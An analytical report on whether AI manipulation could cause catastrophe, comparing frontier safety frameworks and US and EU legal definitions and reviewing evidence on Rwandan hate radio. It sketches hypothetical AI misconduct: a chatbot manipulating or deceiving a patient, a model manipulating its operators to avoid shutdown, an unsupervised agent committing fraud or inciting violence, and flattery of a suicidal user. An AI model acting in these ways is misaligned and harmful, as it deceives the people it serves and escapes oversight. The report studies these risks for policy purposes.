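# Could AI-Enabled Manipulation Cause a Catastrophe?

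## The question and the terms it needs

People who study AI risk disagree about how much damage AI systems could do by influencing people. Some think a persuasive system could help cause mass death, or harm of a similar size, by swinging an election, turning part of a population towards violence or talking individuals into acting for an attacker. Others think AI systems would do real harm, but would mislead many people slightly and few badly, and that most of the damage could be corrected.

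AI companies have split on the same point. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook on severe dangers. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Neither company treats the matter as settled. Google DeepMind marks its entry as exploratory, and OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after a model came close to the framework's highest cyber threshold.

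### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers evidence that a person can examine and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses the person's ability to reason. It treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion is not persuasion, because it restricts people's options by force or threat and can leave their opinions unchanged.

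King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI model that gives someone the facts for a healthcare choice with one that uses fear to push them into a bad choice. Extending this example shows how all four terms differ. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to keep taking a heart drug, and the people who run the chatbot want him to stop.

- The chatbot lays out the trial results on side effects, he checks them with his doctor, and he stops. That is rational persuasion.
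- He has mentioned panic attacks, and every reply comes back to the one patient who died, until he is too frightened to weigh anything else. That is manipulation, though each sentence may be true.
- The chatbot cites a study that does not exist. That is deception.
- The chatbot threatens to send his medical records to his employer unless he stops. That is coercion, and he may still believe that the drug works.

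These definitions identify manipulation by its method, whatever the result. Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, the wrong of bypassing someone's reason, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for that person. King's definition is narrower because it makes a harmful choice part of manipulation. A catastrophe is a matter of outcomes, so honest persuasion could also contribute to one, for example if sincere and well-argued appeals led people into a war. The victims also need not be the people whose minds changed. A recruit who plants a bomb harms others but may regard the act as entirely in his own interest.

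For the same reason, most of the relevant experiments measure persuasion in general. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because a participant who changes their mind may have responded to fair arguments, unfair ones or both. The channel matters too. In this report, conversational persuasion is a two-way exchange between a person and an AI system, in which each reply can respond to what the person just said. Broadcast propaganda sends one message to a mass audience, for example by radio.

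### Safety frameworks and effect sizes

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Each framework covers a few classes of danger, called risk domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. In each domain, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its rules require extra safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a Critical Capability Level. Most thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more harm an actor could do with AI than without it. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures it against the tools available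 in 2021.

Uplift is fairly easy to picture for a weapon, where a novice with a model succeeds at a laboratory step that a novice with a textbook fails. For persuasion, the baseline includes campaign staff, advertisers, television and social media, all of which changed minds before chatbots existed. AI provides uplift only if it shifts people's views further than these do, or as far for less money.

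Experiments usually express such gains as a percentage-point effect, which is the difference in attitude or vote share between people who received a message and a control group. If 40% of the control group support a policy and 44% of those who talked to a chatbot do, the effect is four percentage points. The same result can be described as a 10% rise in the number of supporters, which sounds larger. Many studies instead ask for a position on a scale from 0 to 100, where a four-point effect is an average. Everyone may have moved four points, or one person in 25 may have moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest did not move at all. The average is the same in both cases, but for some kinds of catastrophe only the second would matter.

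Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side or turned over information cards that were also slanted, and then rated the belief again. The difference between the groups therefore shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, which is probably less than the difference from people who read nothing. Any effect also applies only to the people the message reaches, so a four-point effect among 5% of voters is 0.2 points across the electorate, before accounting for any fading over time. King cautions more generally that behaviour in a controlled setting need not predict behaviour outside it.

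### The argument for catastrophe

The case that AI persuasion could cause a catastrophe needs several claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others. Set out as premises, they are:

1. Persuasion has helped cause mass death before.
2. AI persuades better or more cheaply than earlier means.
3. The effect survives outside experiments.
4. Some route leads from changed minds to severe harm, meaning harm large enough to fall under a framework or law.
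5. The harm cannot be stopped or undone in time.

The argument depends least on its historical premise. A danger can be real without precedent, and OpenAI notes that severe risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. History can still provide a reason to think the rest of the argument is possible, by showing that people who have come to believe certain things will do the killing themselves, with weapons they already have.

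The claim about AI's advantage is a claim of uplift, and the word "cheaply" matters in it. A system no more convincing than a paid canvasser would still change who can run a large campaign if it let a dozen people do the work of ten thousand. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic of OpenAI's decision who thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. That supports the second premise but not the three after it, since a persuasive model causes large-scale harm only if its effects last in ordinary life and lead to a terrible outcome.

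Much of the disagreement is over how precisely someone must describe the route to catastrophe. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm, measure the relevant capability, and show that the harm is new with AI and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria overlap heavily with premises 2, 4 and 5. The measurement requirement also brings in premise 3, because a test of persuasion is useful only if its results track what happens outside the test. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected to the removal of persuasion and, more broadly, to defending only against moves that one can lay out in detail. His worry has some force here, because a skilled manipulator would choose a route that nobody had written down. But without a limit, the same reasoning would put every capability into every framework, so it can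 justify lowering the standard of proof for a route but not removing it.

The argument is most threatening when its premises are combined. One operator could run the same system in millions of conversations at once, tailor each to the person in it, and push everyone towards the same action in the same week, before opponents knew there was anything to respond to.

### Three ways persuasion adds up

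Changed minds can add up to a large harm in three quite different ways, and the evidence that bears on each is different.

Manipulation may influence many people slightly. In a close election, for example, a small average shift in votes can change the government. Akbulut and colleagues give this possibility as one reason for studying mild effects, because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. The right evidence here is the average effect, how many people the message reaches, how long the change lasts and how close the contest is.

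Manipulation may change a few people a great deal even if its average effect is near zero. If months of conversation left one user in a million ready to kill (an invented rate), a service with 100 million users would have produced 100 such people, but an experiment on 10,000 volunteers would most likely have included none. The evidence therefore has to come from individual cases, and from some estimate of how many of those people would have turned violent anyway.

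Manipulation may also work by getting one person in a key position to act once, such as an engineer who hands over a password or an officer who believes a forged order. The risk then depends on the chance of success per attempt and the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give about a 63% chance that at least one works. Real attempts are less independent, since the first employee to become suspicious can warn the others.

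The third pattern mostly belongs to an "enabling route", where manipulation is one step in another catastrophe, such as a cyberattack or a coup. On a "standalone route", changing people's minds causes the catastrophe directly. The difference affects how a danger is classified. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion, but it still studies long-range autonomy, which it defines to include successful social engineering (tricking people into giving access or help).

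### The case that the harms are diffuse and bounded

The opposing view claims that the harm would be diffuse and that it would be bounded, and these claims are easy to confuse. Harm is diffuse if it consists of many small injuries spread over people and time, and bounded if its total cannot exceed some limit. Diffuse harm is not necessarily bounded. Smoking kills one person at a time, over decades, and the total runs to millions. Someone who denies that AI persuasion could be catastrophic therefore has to argue for a limit, and there are several reasons to expect one.

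The first is that persuasion depends on how its targets respond, while a virus spreads through people whatever they think of it. A message has to reach someone, convince them, stay convincing, and then get them to act, and people drop out at each step. Far more people will change a survey answer than a vote, and hardly any will hurt a stranger. On this view, total harm grows much more slowly than the audience. But beliefs can also spread from person to person, through rumour and imitation, so a campaign need not reach everyone directly.

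Competition also limits the effect. Parties, churches, newspapers, advertisers and relatives already try to influence the same people, and an opponent can use the same AI tools to argue the other way. Any one side may therefore gain little extra influence, even if every side's messages improve. This argument is weaker where one actor controls the communication channels or opponents are slow to respond.

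The harm from manipulation can also be undone over time, as beliefs change back, lies get exposed and elections come round again. Google DeepMind partly accepts this point but keeps manipulation in its framework. It cites the "lower velocity" of the harm and the viability of social defences as reasons against very costly protection for a model's weights, the files that would let a thief run it. But it recommends the same security level for its first thresholds on cyberattack and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it accepts that manipulation does harm more slowly without ranking it below those dangers.

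An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune said persuasion risk is vaguer than the risk of AI helping with a chemical or biological weapon, and hard to evaluate before release. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious uses through OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide remedies, such as standards for labelling where content comes from. These are reasons to manage the risk by other means, but a risk that is hard to define can still be large.

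The bounded view is weakest when an attacker targets a single person in a key position, because losing targets at each step offers no protection if the attacker needs only one success. Its defenders can answer that the resulting disaster is a cyberattack or a coup, and that a framework should count it as one. For slow harm, they answer that many separate injuries over twenty years are a social problem and not a catastrophe. Whether that holds depends on how "catastrophe" is defined.

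## What counts as a catastrophe

Laws in California, New York and the European Union, along with two of OpenAI's own policies, set how severe a harm from advanced AI must be before special rules apply. The thresholds range from 50 deaths to thousands, though the EU's law gives no number. For manipulation, the number matters less than which harms the documents count and which ways of causing them they include.

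### The definitions in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms. OpenAI is rewriting the framework and may not keep this definition, but it was still applying the framework on 1 September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cyber capability.

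OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026 has a much lower bar. The "systemic risks" it covers include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote "including", so these figures are an example and not a minimum. The company acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

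Those figures resemble the ones in the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created. A catastrophic risk there is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

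- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting property by lying.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside AI models, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. An earlier version set a higher bar of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to a California Assembly analysis.

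New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the Act only after lawmakers accepted a rewrite based on California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* made the change, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York is stricter in some other respects, such as its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, where California generally allows 15 days.

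Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. That impact may come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. The most important threshold in practice is for training: the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced models if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

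| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? | Link between model and harm | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | No | A causal path that frontier AI enables | Harm is immediate or beyond remedy |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 dead | $1 billion of property damage or losses | Yes | Model materially contributes | None; the figures are examples |
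| California's Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | Yes | Model materially contributes | One of the listed kinds of conduct |
| New York's Act, from 2027 | Same as California | Same, with share prices expressly excluded | Yes | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU AI Act | No figure | No figure | No | Risk is specific to the most capable models | Significant impact on the EU market |

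### What the wording does

Even on the lowest reading of "thousands" and "hundreds of billions", the *Preparedness Framework* sets a threshold 40 times as high as the state laws do for deaths and 200 times as high for financial damage. OpenAI's governance framework also leaves injuries out of its figure, while California counts a serious injury the same as a death.

For manipulation, the wording on money may matter more. If a convincing fake announcement about a large bank wiped $300 billion off share prices, the loss could be "economic damage" under the *Preparedness Framework*, though the case would be weak if prices recovered by the evening. The loss would not count under New York's Act, because lost share value is not damage to property. California lawmakers also amended their bill to exclude lost share value, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

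The phrase "single incident" is harder to interpret, because neither state defines it. It might mean one event at one place and time, or everything that follows from one cause. California's wording favours the second reading. It requires the deaths to arise from an incident that involves the model doing something on the list, so the incident seems to be the model's conduct, and the deaths can come later. A model that escaped its operators once and caused deaths for months afterwards would probably count as one incident. A thousand harmful conversations are a less clear case, because a lawyer could argue either that the release of the faulty model was the incident or that each conversation was a separate one. Insurers faced the same problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed for two occurrences, one per plane, and juries reached different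 answers for different insurers, whose policy wording varied.

There are good reasons to have such a clause. It gives a regulator a date and an event to investigate. It also separates disasters from the steady number of deaths linked to an ordinary product. A product linked to 100 deaths a year reaches 2,000 in twenty years, and almost anything in wide use eventually passes a fixed total. When harm comes all at once, nobody has time to learn from the first victims and protect the rest. Separate harms allow that time, but only if someone notices the connection, and a coroner who records a suicide may have no reason to look at the dead person's chat history.

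The *Preparedness Framework* does not require deaths to occur in a single incident or within a set time, so its severity criterion alone would allow them to be added up over any period. A separate criterion limits the total by requiring that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

"Materially contribute" requires a looser causal link than uplift does. Suppose that a massacre kills 1,000 people, and that AI-written propaganda caused only 30 of those deaths because most of the killers would have acted anyway (both numbers are invented). Measured by uplift, the 30 deaths fall below the bar. But on the natural reading of the state laws, the bar of 50 applies to the whole event, and the model's contribution only has to be material. Neither law gives a test for what counts as material, and whether 3% is enough is debatable. People who want the law to cover manipulation should like this wording,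 since persuasion is rarely the only cause of an event.

### Whether manipulation can qualify in California

Manipulation is not on the list of qualifying conduct, so a case of manipulation can qualify only if it is also one of the listed acts, which could happen in a few ways. In its findings, the California Legislature gave AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risk.

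Fraud is the clearest example. If an AI agent running without supervision tricked a company's finance staff into sending more than $1 billion to a false account, that would be theft by false pretence and would qualify as a catastrophe even if nobody died. A million small frauds with the same total would qualify only if a court treated them as one incident.

Talking someone into a killing might also qualify. Section 31 of California's Penal Code treats a person who advises and encourages a crime as a principal in it, so a human who persuades someone else to commit murder can be guilty of it too. An unsupervised model that talked a user into a bombing with 60 victims would arguably have done the same. But murder depends on a mental state, and no one has settled how to attribute one to a model. Encouraging a suicide is a separate offence under section 401 and is not on the list. A model could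 also manipulate its own operators into leaving it running, which would be evading control and would count if more than 50 deaths or injuries followed.

None of this covers the case people usually have in mind when they worry about AI propaganda, in which a government, party or armed group directs the model. In that case, humans supervise the model and its user controls it, and the danger comes from what the user wants. Even if such a campaign led to 100,000 deaths by ordinary weapons, it would not meet California's definition. The exclusion for publicly available information could narrow the definition further, since propaganda often repeats claims that anyone can find, though a conversation tailored to one person's fears would not be publicly available.

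A developer could therefore leave most manipulation out of the framework that California requires it to publish. OpenAI's governance framework has to satisfy both California and the EU, and it probably includes an entry for harmful manipulation more because of the EU's rules than California's.

### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to compare using four cases, two historical and two invented. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, radio stations urged listeners to kill. In 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies reported signs of foreign interference. In the first invented case, a thousand people kill themselves over a year, each after long conversations with the same chatbot. In the second, AI-generated falsehoods slowly reduce public trust in courts, news and elections, with no single identifiable event.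 We assume that a frontier model did the persuading in each case, although this was not true of Rwanda.

| Case | *Preparedness Framework*, severity only | *Frontier Governance Framework* | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide | Yes | Yes | Only if the model acted unsupervised or escaped control | Yes, if the effects reach the EU |
| Annulled election | No | Yes, as a listed type of risk, but below the figures | No | Probably |
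| 1,000 suicides in a year | Borderline | Not on the figures, unless they are one incident | No | Possibly, as harm to public health |
| Slow fall in trust | No | Only if someone is distorting behaviour on purpose | No | Possibly, as harm to society as a whole |

The Rwandan genocide killed hundreds of thousands of people in about a hundred days, far more than the death thresholds require. If propaganda caused only one in a hundred of 500,000 deaths (again an invented share), that would be 5,000 deaths, enough for the *Preparedness Framework*. The genocide also meets the single-incident clause, because individual massacres killed far more than 50 people each. Only the lists of conduct in the state laws exclude it, since human beings ran the radio stations.

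The court's cancellation of Romania's vote caused no deaths, and the economic damage could hardly have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, since Romania's annual output is less than $400 billion. The case falls under OpenAI's governance framework, which lists election interference as a form of harmful manipulation. For cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI sets three tiers each and estimates how severe and how likely the harms are. It has no tiers for manipulation and says its approach to assessing it is at an early stage, so its description covers both a single fake post and a stolen national election. The EU's definition probably covers the case too, because one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, includes negative effects on democratic processes.

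The oddest result is that, on a narrow reading of "single incident", 51 deaths in an afternoon exceed the figure in the governance framework and a thousand suicides over a year do not. A thousand deaths also falls short of the "thousands" in the *Preparedness Framework*, although many more people survive a suicide attempt than die, and adding those with grave injuries could take the total over the line. California requires a developer to report a loss of control over its model that causes even one death or injury. But a chatbot that flatters a suicidal user may be behaving as its developer built it to, in which case there is no loss of control to report. The suicides might also fall outside the EU's definition, which covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, if older and weaker models did the same damage.

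Falling trust meets none of the numerical thresholds. OpenAI's entry on manipulation can cover it if a campaign causes it deliberately, but not if it is a by-product of easily produced content from thousands of unconnected people. Only the EU's wording is broad enough to cover the second case, and what counts as a "significant impact" under it is a matter of judgement.

### Whether political harm needs its own unit

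Both political cases count as catastrophes only under definitions that set no numerical threshold. This could be evidence that they are not catastrophes, or that drafters have been counting the wrong things.

Suppose a faction uses AI persuasion and forged orders to take power in a country of 80 million people. It abolishes elections for good but governs competently, kills no one and perhaps damages no property. This still hardly seems a lesser disaster than a fraud that costs a company $1 billion. Everyone in the country has lost the power to remove their rulers, which wrongs each of them even if the rulers are kind. They have also lost their main means of correcting later mistakes, so wars, famines and purges become more likely.

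A famine fifteen years after a takeover is unlikely to count as part of the same incident under the existing thresholds. A defender of those thresholds could reply that the later deaths will count when they become foreseeable, but by then the takeover, which is the event worth preventing, will already have happened.

OpenAI has already accepted a version of the argument in another domain. It tracks AI self-improvement as a severe risk, and it describes the harm at the Critical level as its oversight no longer being enough to identify and contain new dangers, without specifying a death toll. The company treats losing the ability to correct AI systems as severe because of what could follow, and a population's loss of the ability to correct its government seems to deserve the same treatment. The parallel is limited, however, because OpenAI ties the self-improvement threshold to something it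 can measure, such as making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

Critics of a political bar have a point, because almost anything can qualify when there is nothing to count. The losing side in many elections says that manipulation robbed voters of a real choice, and a company that had to restrict any model able to "undermine democratic processes" would end up deciding which political arguments do that. A company could also always say that nothing has met the bar, since the bar is undefined. That seems the likelier failure when the company has a product to sell, and OpenAI's entry for manipulation, which has no tiers and no severity estimate, is already open to it.

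Converting political harm into money, so that the existing thresholds cover it, would make the same harm count as severe in a large economy and minor in a smaller one. If losing self-government cut output by 5% (an invented figure), a country with a $4 trillion economy would lose $200 billion a year and cross the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold, while Romania would lose less than $20 billion. Under a dictatorship that kept the economy growing, the harm might not count at all.

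But the critics have shown only that a threshold needs something countable, and political harm can be counted. One possible measure is the number of people who lose the ability to remove their government, multiplied by how long the loss lasts. About 19 million Romanians waited about five months for a new presidential vote, which comes to roughly 8 million person-years. That overstates the loss, since they had elected a parliament days before the annulment. The imagined takeover would pass the same total in about five weeks and keep adding to it for as long as the regime lasted. The measure therefore distinguishes a damaged election from the end of elections, which none of the current definitions does.

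This measure is hard to apply in some cases. If manipulation swings a vote and the winner then governs lawfully for four years, it is unclear whether the voters lost self-government or used it badly, and someone would first have to prove that the manipulation decided the result. A slow fall in trust would count only once it disabled an institution. That is a reasonable threshold, though people who think the loss of trust is itself the catastrophe will find the measure too narrow.

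There is no natural way to convert person-years of lost self-government into deaths, but existing definitions already set thresholds in both lives and dollars without a natural exchange rate between them. California's figures work out to about $20 million per victim, and the lowest reading of OpenAI's gives $100 million. Drafters would have to choose the threshold for political harm by judgement, as California's drafters did when they changed theirs from 100 deaths to 50 deaths or serious injuries.

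## Propaganda and mass killing before AI

The argument for catastrophe starts from the premise that persuasion has helped cause mass death before, and the most cited case is Rwanda. Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority, while a popular radio station urged listeners to join in. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers there, compared Rwandan radio to the voice of God, and other writers have called the station "radio machete". Researchers who tried to measure the station's influence found a much smaller effect than those phrases suggest, though its broadcasts may still account for tens of thousands of deaths.

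### Estimating the effect of a radio station

Hutu hardliners with close ties to the government founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993. Its mix of politics, pop music, gossip and phone-in shows soon made it the most popular station in Rwanda. On 6 April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana, and extremists took over the government within days. The morning after he died, state-run Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM gave the news. RTLM's presenters called Tutsi cockroaches, described killing them as self-defence and made it clear that nobody would be punished for it. Sometimes they read out the names of people to attack and where to find them.

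It is hard to tell how much of the killing the station caused, because its founders chose where to put the transmitters. The stronger one stood on Mount Muhe in the north-west, the political base of several leading extremists. If villages with good reception were more violent, the broadcasts may have been the reason, or the founders may have targeted places that were already hostile to Tutsi. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to separate these explanations. An FM signal needs a fairly clear line from transmitter to receiver, so a village behind a ridge may not receive a station that the next village can.

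He used radio engineers' software to calculate whether an ordinary radio would receive RTLM in each 90-metre square of the country, which gave him the share of each village with reception. He compared villages only with others in the same commune, a district with about eight villages in his sample, and adjusted for each village's distance from the transmitter, altitude and ruggedness. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from whether a hill blocked the signal. They were unrelated to the other village characteristics he could measure, as expected if they were close to random.

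He measured violence by the number of people Rwanda's local gacaca courts later prosecuted. Villages with full reception had 62–69% more people prosecuted than villages with none. Few villages were at either extreme, and the average village had reception over only 19% of its area. A more realistic comparison is between villages whose coverage differed by one standard deviation, or about 23 percentage points. That difference was associated with 12–13% more people prosecuted.

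Courts may have prosecuted more people in some villages for reasons other than the level of violence, so Yanagizawa-Drott ran two checks. First, he found that reception of Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less hatred than RTLM, had no detectable effect on prosecutions. Second, in a 1999–2000 household survey, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception reported that more of their children had died, but only among families who had lived in the village during the genocide.

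Militia violence also depended on reception in neighbouring villages. When the share of people within 10 kilometres who could receive the station was 18 percentage points higher, again one standard deviation, participation in militia violence was about 48% higher. This estimate is imprecise, and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about a quarter of that figure. He found no effect from reception beyond 10 kilometres, and no such spillover among people who killed outside the militias.

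Yanagizawa-Drott then used these results to estimate how many people would have taken part if there had been no broadcasts.

| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Share due to RTLM | Number due to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | about 77,000 | 29% | about 22,000 |
| Individual | about 433,000 | 6.5% | about 28,000 |
| Total | about 510,000 | 9.9% | about 51,000 |

He attributes about 6,000 of the 22,000 militia members to RTLM reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in nearby villages. The calculation assumes that nothing would have replaced RTLM, but without it, extremists might have made more use of Radio Rwanda.

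The number of deaths is much less certain, because there are no reliable death counts for each village. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths. That could be too low, since militias probably did most of the killing and the station affected them most. If militias killed 70% of the victims (a share assumed for illustration), the percentages in the table would give about 110,000 deaths out of 500,000. The 50,000 estimate could also be too high. The historian Alison Des Forges estimated that about three-quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi were killed, and when so few people escape, others would have killed some of the same victims without the broadcasts. Most of this range is far above the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

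### The perpetrators' own accounts

The political scientist Scott Straus tested and rejected the popular belief that hate radio drove the Rwandan genocide. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of his 2007 article, compares four guesses about the range of the radio station RTLM with the dates on which killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes. None fitted well, because killing also began early in many places that probably could not receive RTLM. Straus also found that most of the killing was over by early May, while the most virulent surviving broadcasts date from the middle of May onwards. This second finding rests on little evidence, because only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are known to come from the first month, and eleven have no date.

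His survey of perpetrators is stronger evidence. In 2002 he interviewed 210 men and women, sampled at random from 15 prisons, who had confessed and been sentenced. About 85% of the 176 who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part. When he asked for their most important reason, none named the radio. Most said someone had recruited them in person, usually a local official, another prominent person or a group of violent men who went from house to house or came to the bar or the market. Prisoners may lie, but these prisoners could have shifted some of the blame onto the radio, and few did.

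The two studies' findings are closer than they look. About 15% of Straus's respondents said that radio led them to attack, and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 10% of participation to it. The figures are similar in size, though they measure different things, since people can misjudge what influenced them. If a militia leader acted on what he heard on RTLM, went to a man's door and recruited him, that man would also truthfully say that radio did not lead him to attack. Yanagizawa-Drott's spillover estimate would still count his participation as an effect of the radio.

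Straus also found that people who said radio had incited them committed more violence than the others and were more often leaders. He warns that this does not prove the broadcasts changed them, because the most hostile people may have sought out the station. He concluded that radio had "marginal and conditional effects", spurring some attacks in and around the capital, emboldening local extremists and signalling who was in charge. He kept that conclusion in the 2019 reprint of the longer article. The remaining disagreement is largely due to the two men asking different questions. Straus asked whether radio was the main cause, and Yanagizawa-Drott asked how many fewer people would have taken part without it.

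### Whether reception measures listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticizes how Yanagizawa-Drott measured exposure to RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott had data on where people could receive the station but not on who listened, and Danning argues that the two may differ a great deal. In Zambia and Kenya, people carried portable radios to work and gathered around other people's sets. Rwandan farmers worked on slopes, where the signal was better than in the valleys. Danning also cites a study by Darryl Li that describes a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio against his ear, then climbed down to tell everyone what he had heard.

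This objection does not clearly favour the sceptics. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, exposure differed less between villages than the map suggests, and the comparison would understate the radio's effect. The error would exaggerate the effect only if it followed a pattern linked to violence. Danning gives one reason to suspect a pattern, which is that people may have chosen between hillside and valley homes according to the terrain. He is also suspicious because 34% of households owned a radio while only about 20% of the population could receive RTLM. But people also bought radios to listen to Radio Rwanda, which had eight FM transmitters to RTLM's two.

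Danning also points out that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing when she compared whole communes. But that comparison could easily hide a real effect, because differences in coverage between communes reflect where the founders put the transmitters. Coverage was better in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and where the Tutsi-led rebel army that eventually ended the genocide was advancing. Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by comparing villages within a commune.

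In his last test, Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict which of any two remaining villages had more participants, repeating the exercise on a hundred random divisions of the data. The model was right 64.4% of the time with radio reception included and 64.5% without it. Danning concludes that either something is wrong with the measure or the broadcasts did little. But a real effect can add almost nothing to a model's predictions. If typical differences in reception change participation by 12%, while villages differ several-fold for other reasons, knowing the reception will rarely change a guess about which village had more participants. The test also covered only a village's own reception, while most of the estimated effect on militias came from neighbouring villages.

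Danning's critique makes the 10% figure look less certain than its precision suggests. The figure is one estimate from one country, and no other study has reproduced it. Danning accepts that the broadcasts probably had some effect, and he calls Yanagizawa-Drott's findings "relatively modest".

### Causation in the Media Case

In 2003, in what lawyers call the Media Case, the UN's International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda convicted two founders of the radio station RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and a newspaper editor, Hassan Ngeze, of genocide, incitement to genocide and other crimes. In 2007 the appeal judges overturned most of the convictions, according to *UN Appeals Court Rules Out Genocide Conspiracy in 'Media Case'* (2007). But they also held that RTLM's broadcasts and articles in Ngeze's newspaper, *Kangura*, had "contributed significantly to acts of genocide",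 as *UN Court Slashes Sentences on Media Bosses* (2007) reported.

Part of the reversal was about dates. The ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007) explains that the tribunal could convict only for conduct in 1994, which ruled out most issues of *Kangura*. The trial judges had relied on older issues because a March 1994 competition run by RTLM and the newspaper sent readers back to them. The appeal judges rejected this argument, partly because nobody had proved a substantial link between the competition and the killings. In the full judgment, they also treated RTLM's broadcasts from before 6 April more cautiously than later ones, reasoning that the more time passes between a broadcast and a killing, the more likely the killing had another cause.

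A person can be guilty of directly and publicly inciting genocide even if nobody acts on the words. Instigating genocide, a separate route to conviction, requires that the words contributed substantially to the crime, but prosecutors need not show that the killing would not have happened without them. The tribunal's finding is therefore compatible with both Straus's "marginal" effects and Yanagizawa-Drott's 10%, and doesn't help in choosing between them. The substantial-contribution test is closer to "materially contribute" in the Californian and New York laws than to uplift. The finding also shows that courts are poorly placed to deal with years of gradual conditioning, which Straus's study leaves out too because it focuses on the months of killing.

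### Beliefs, permission and common knowledge

If RTLM added tens of thousands of perpetrators, it may have done so by changing what they believed about Tutsi, telling them killing was permitted, or assuring them others would join. These mechanisms can work together, but each requires something different from the medium, so they have different implications for AI.

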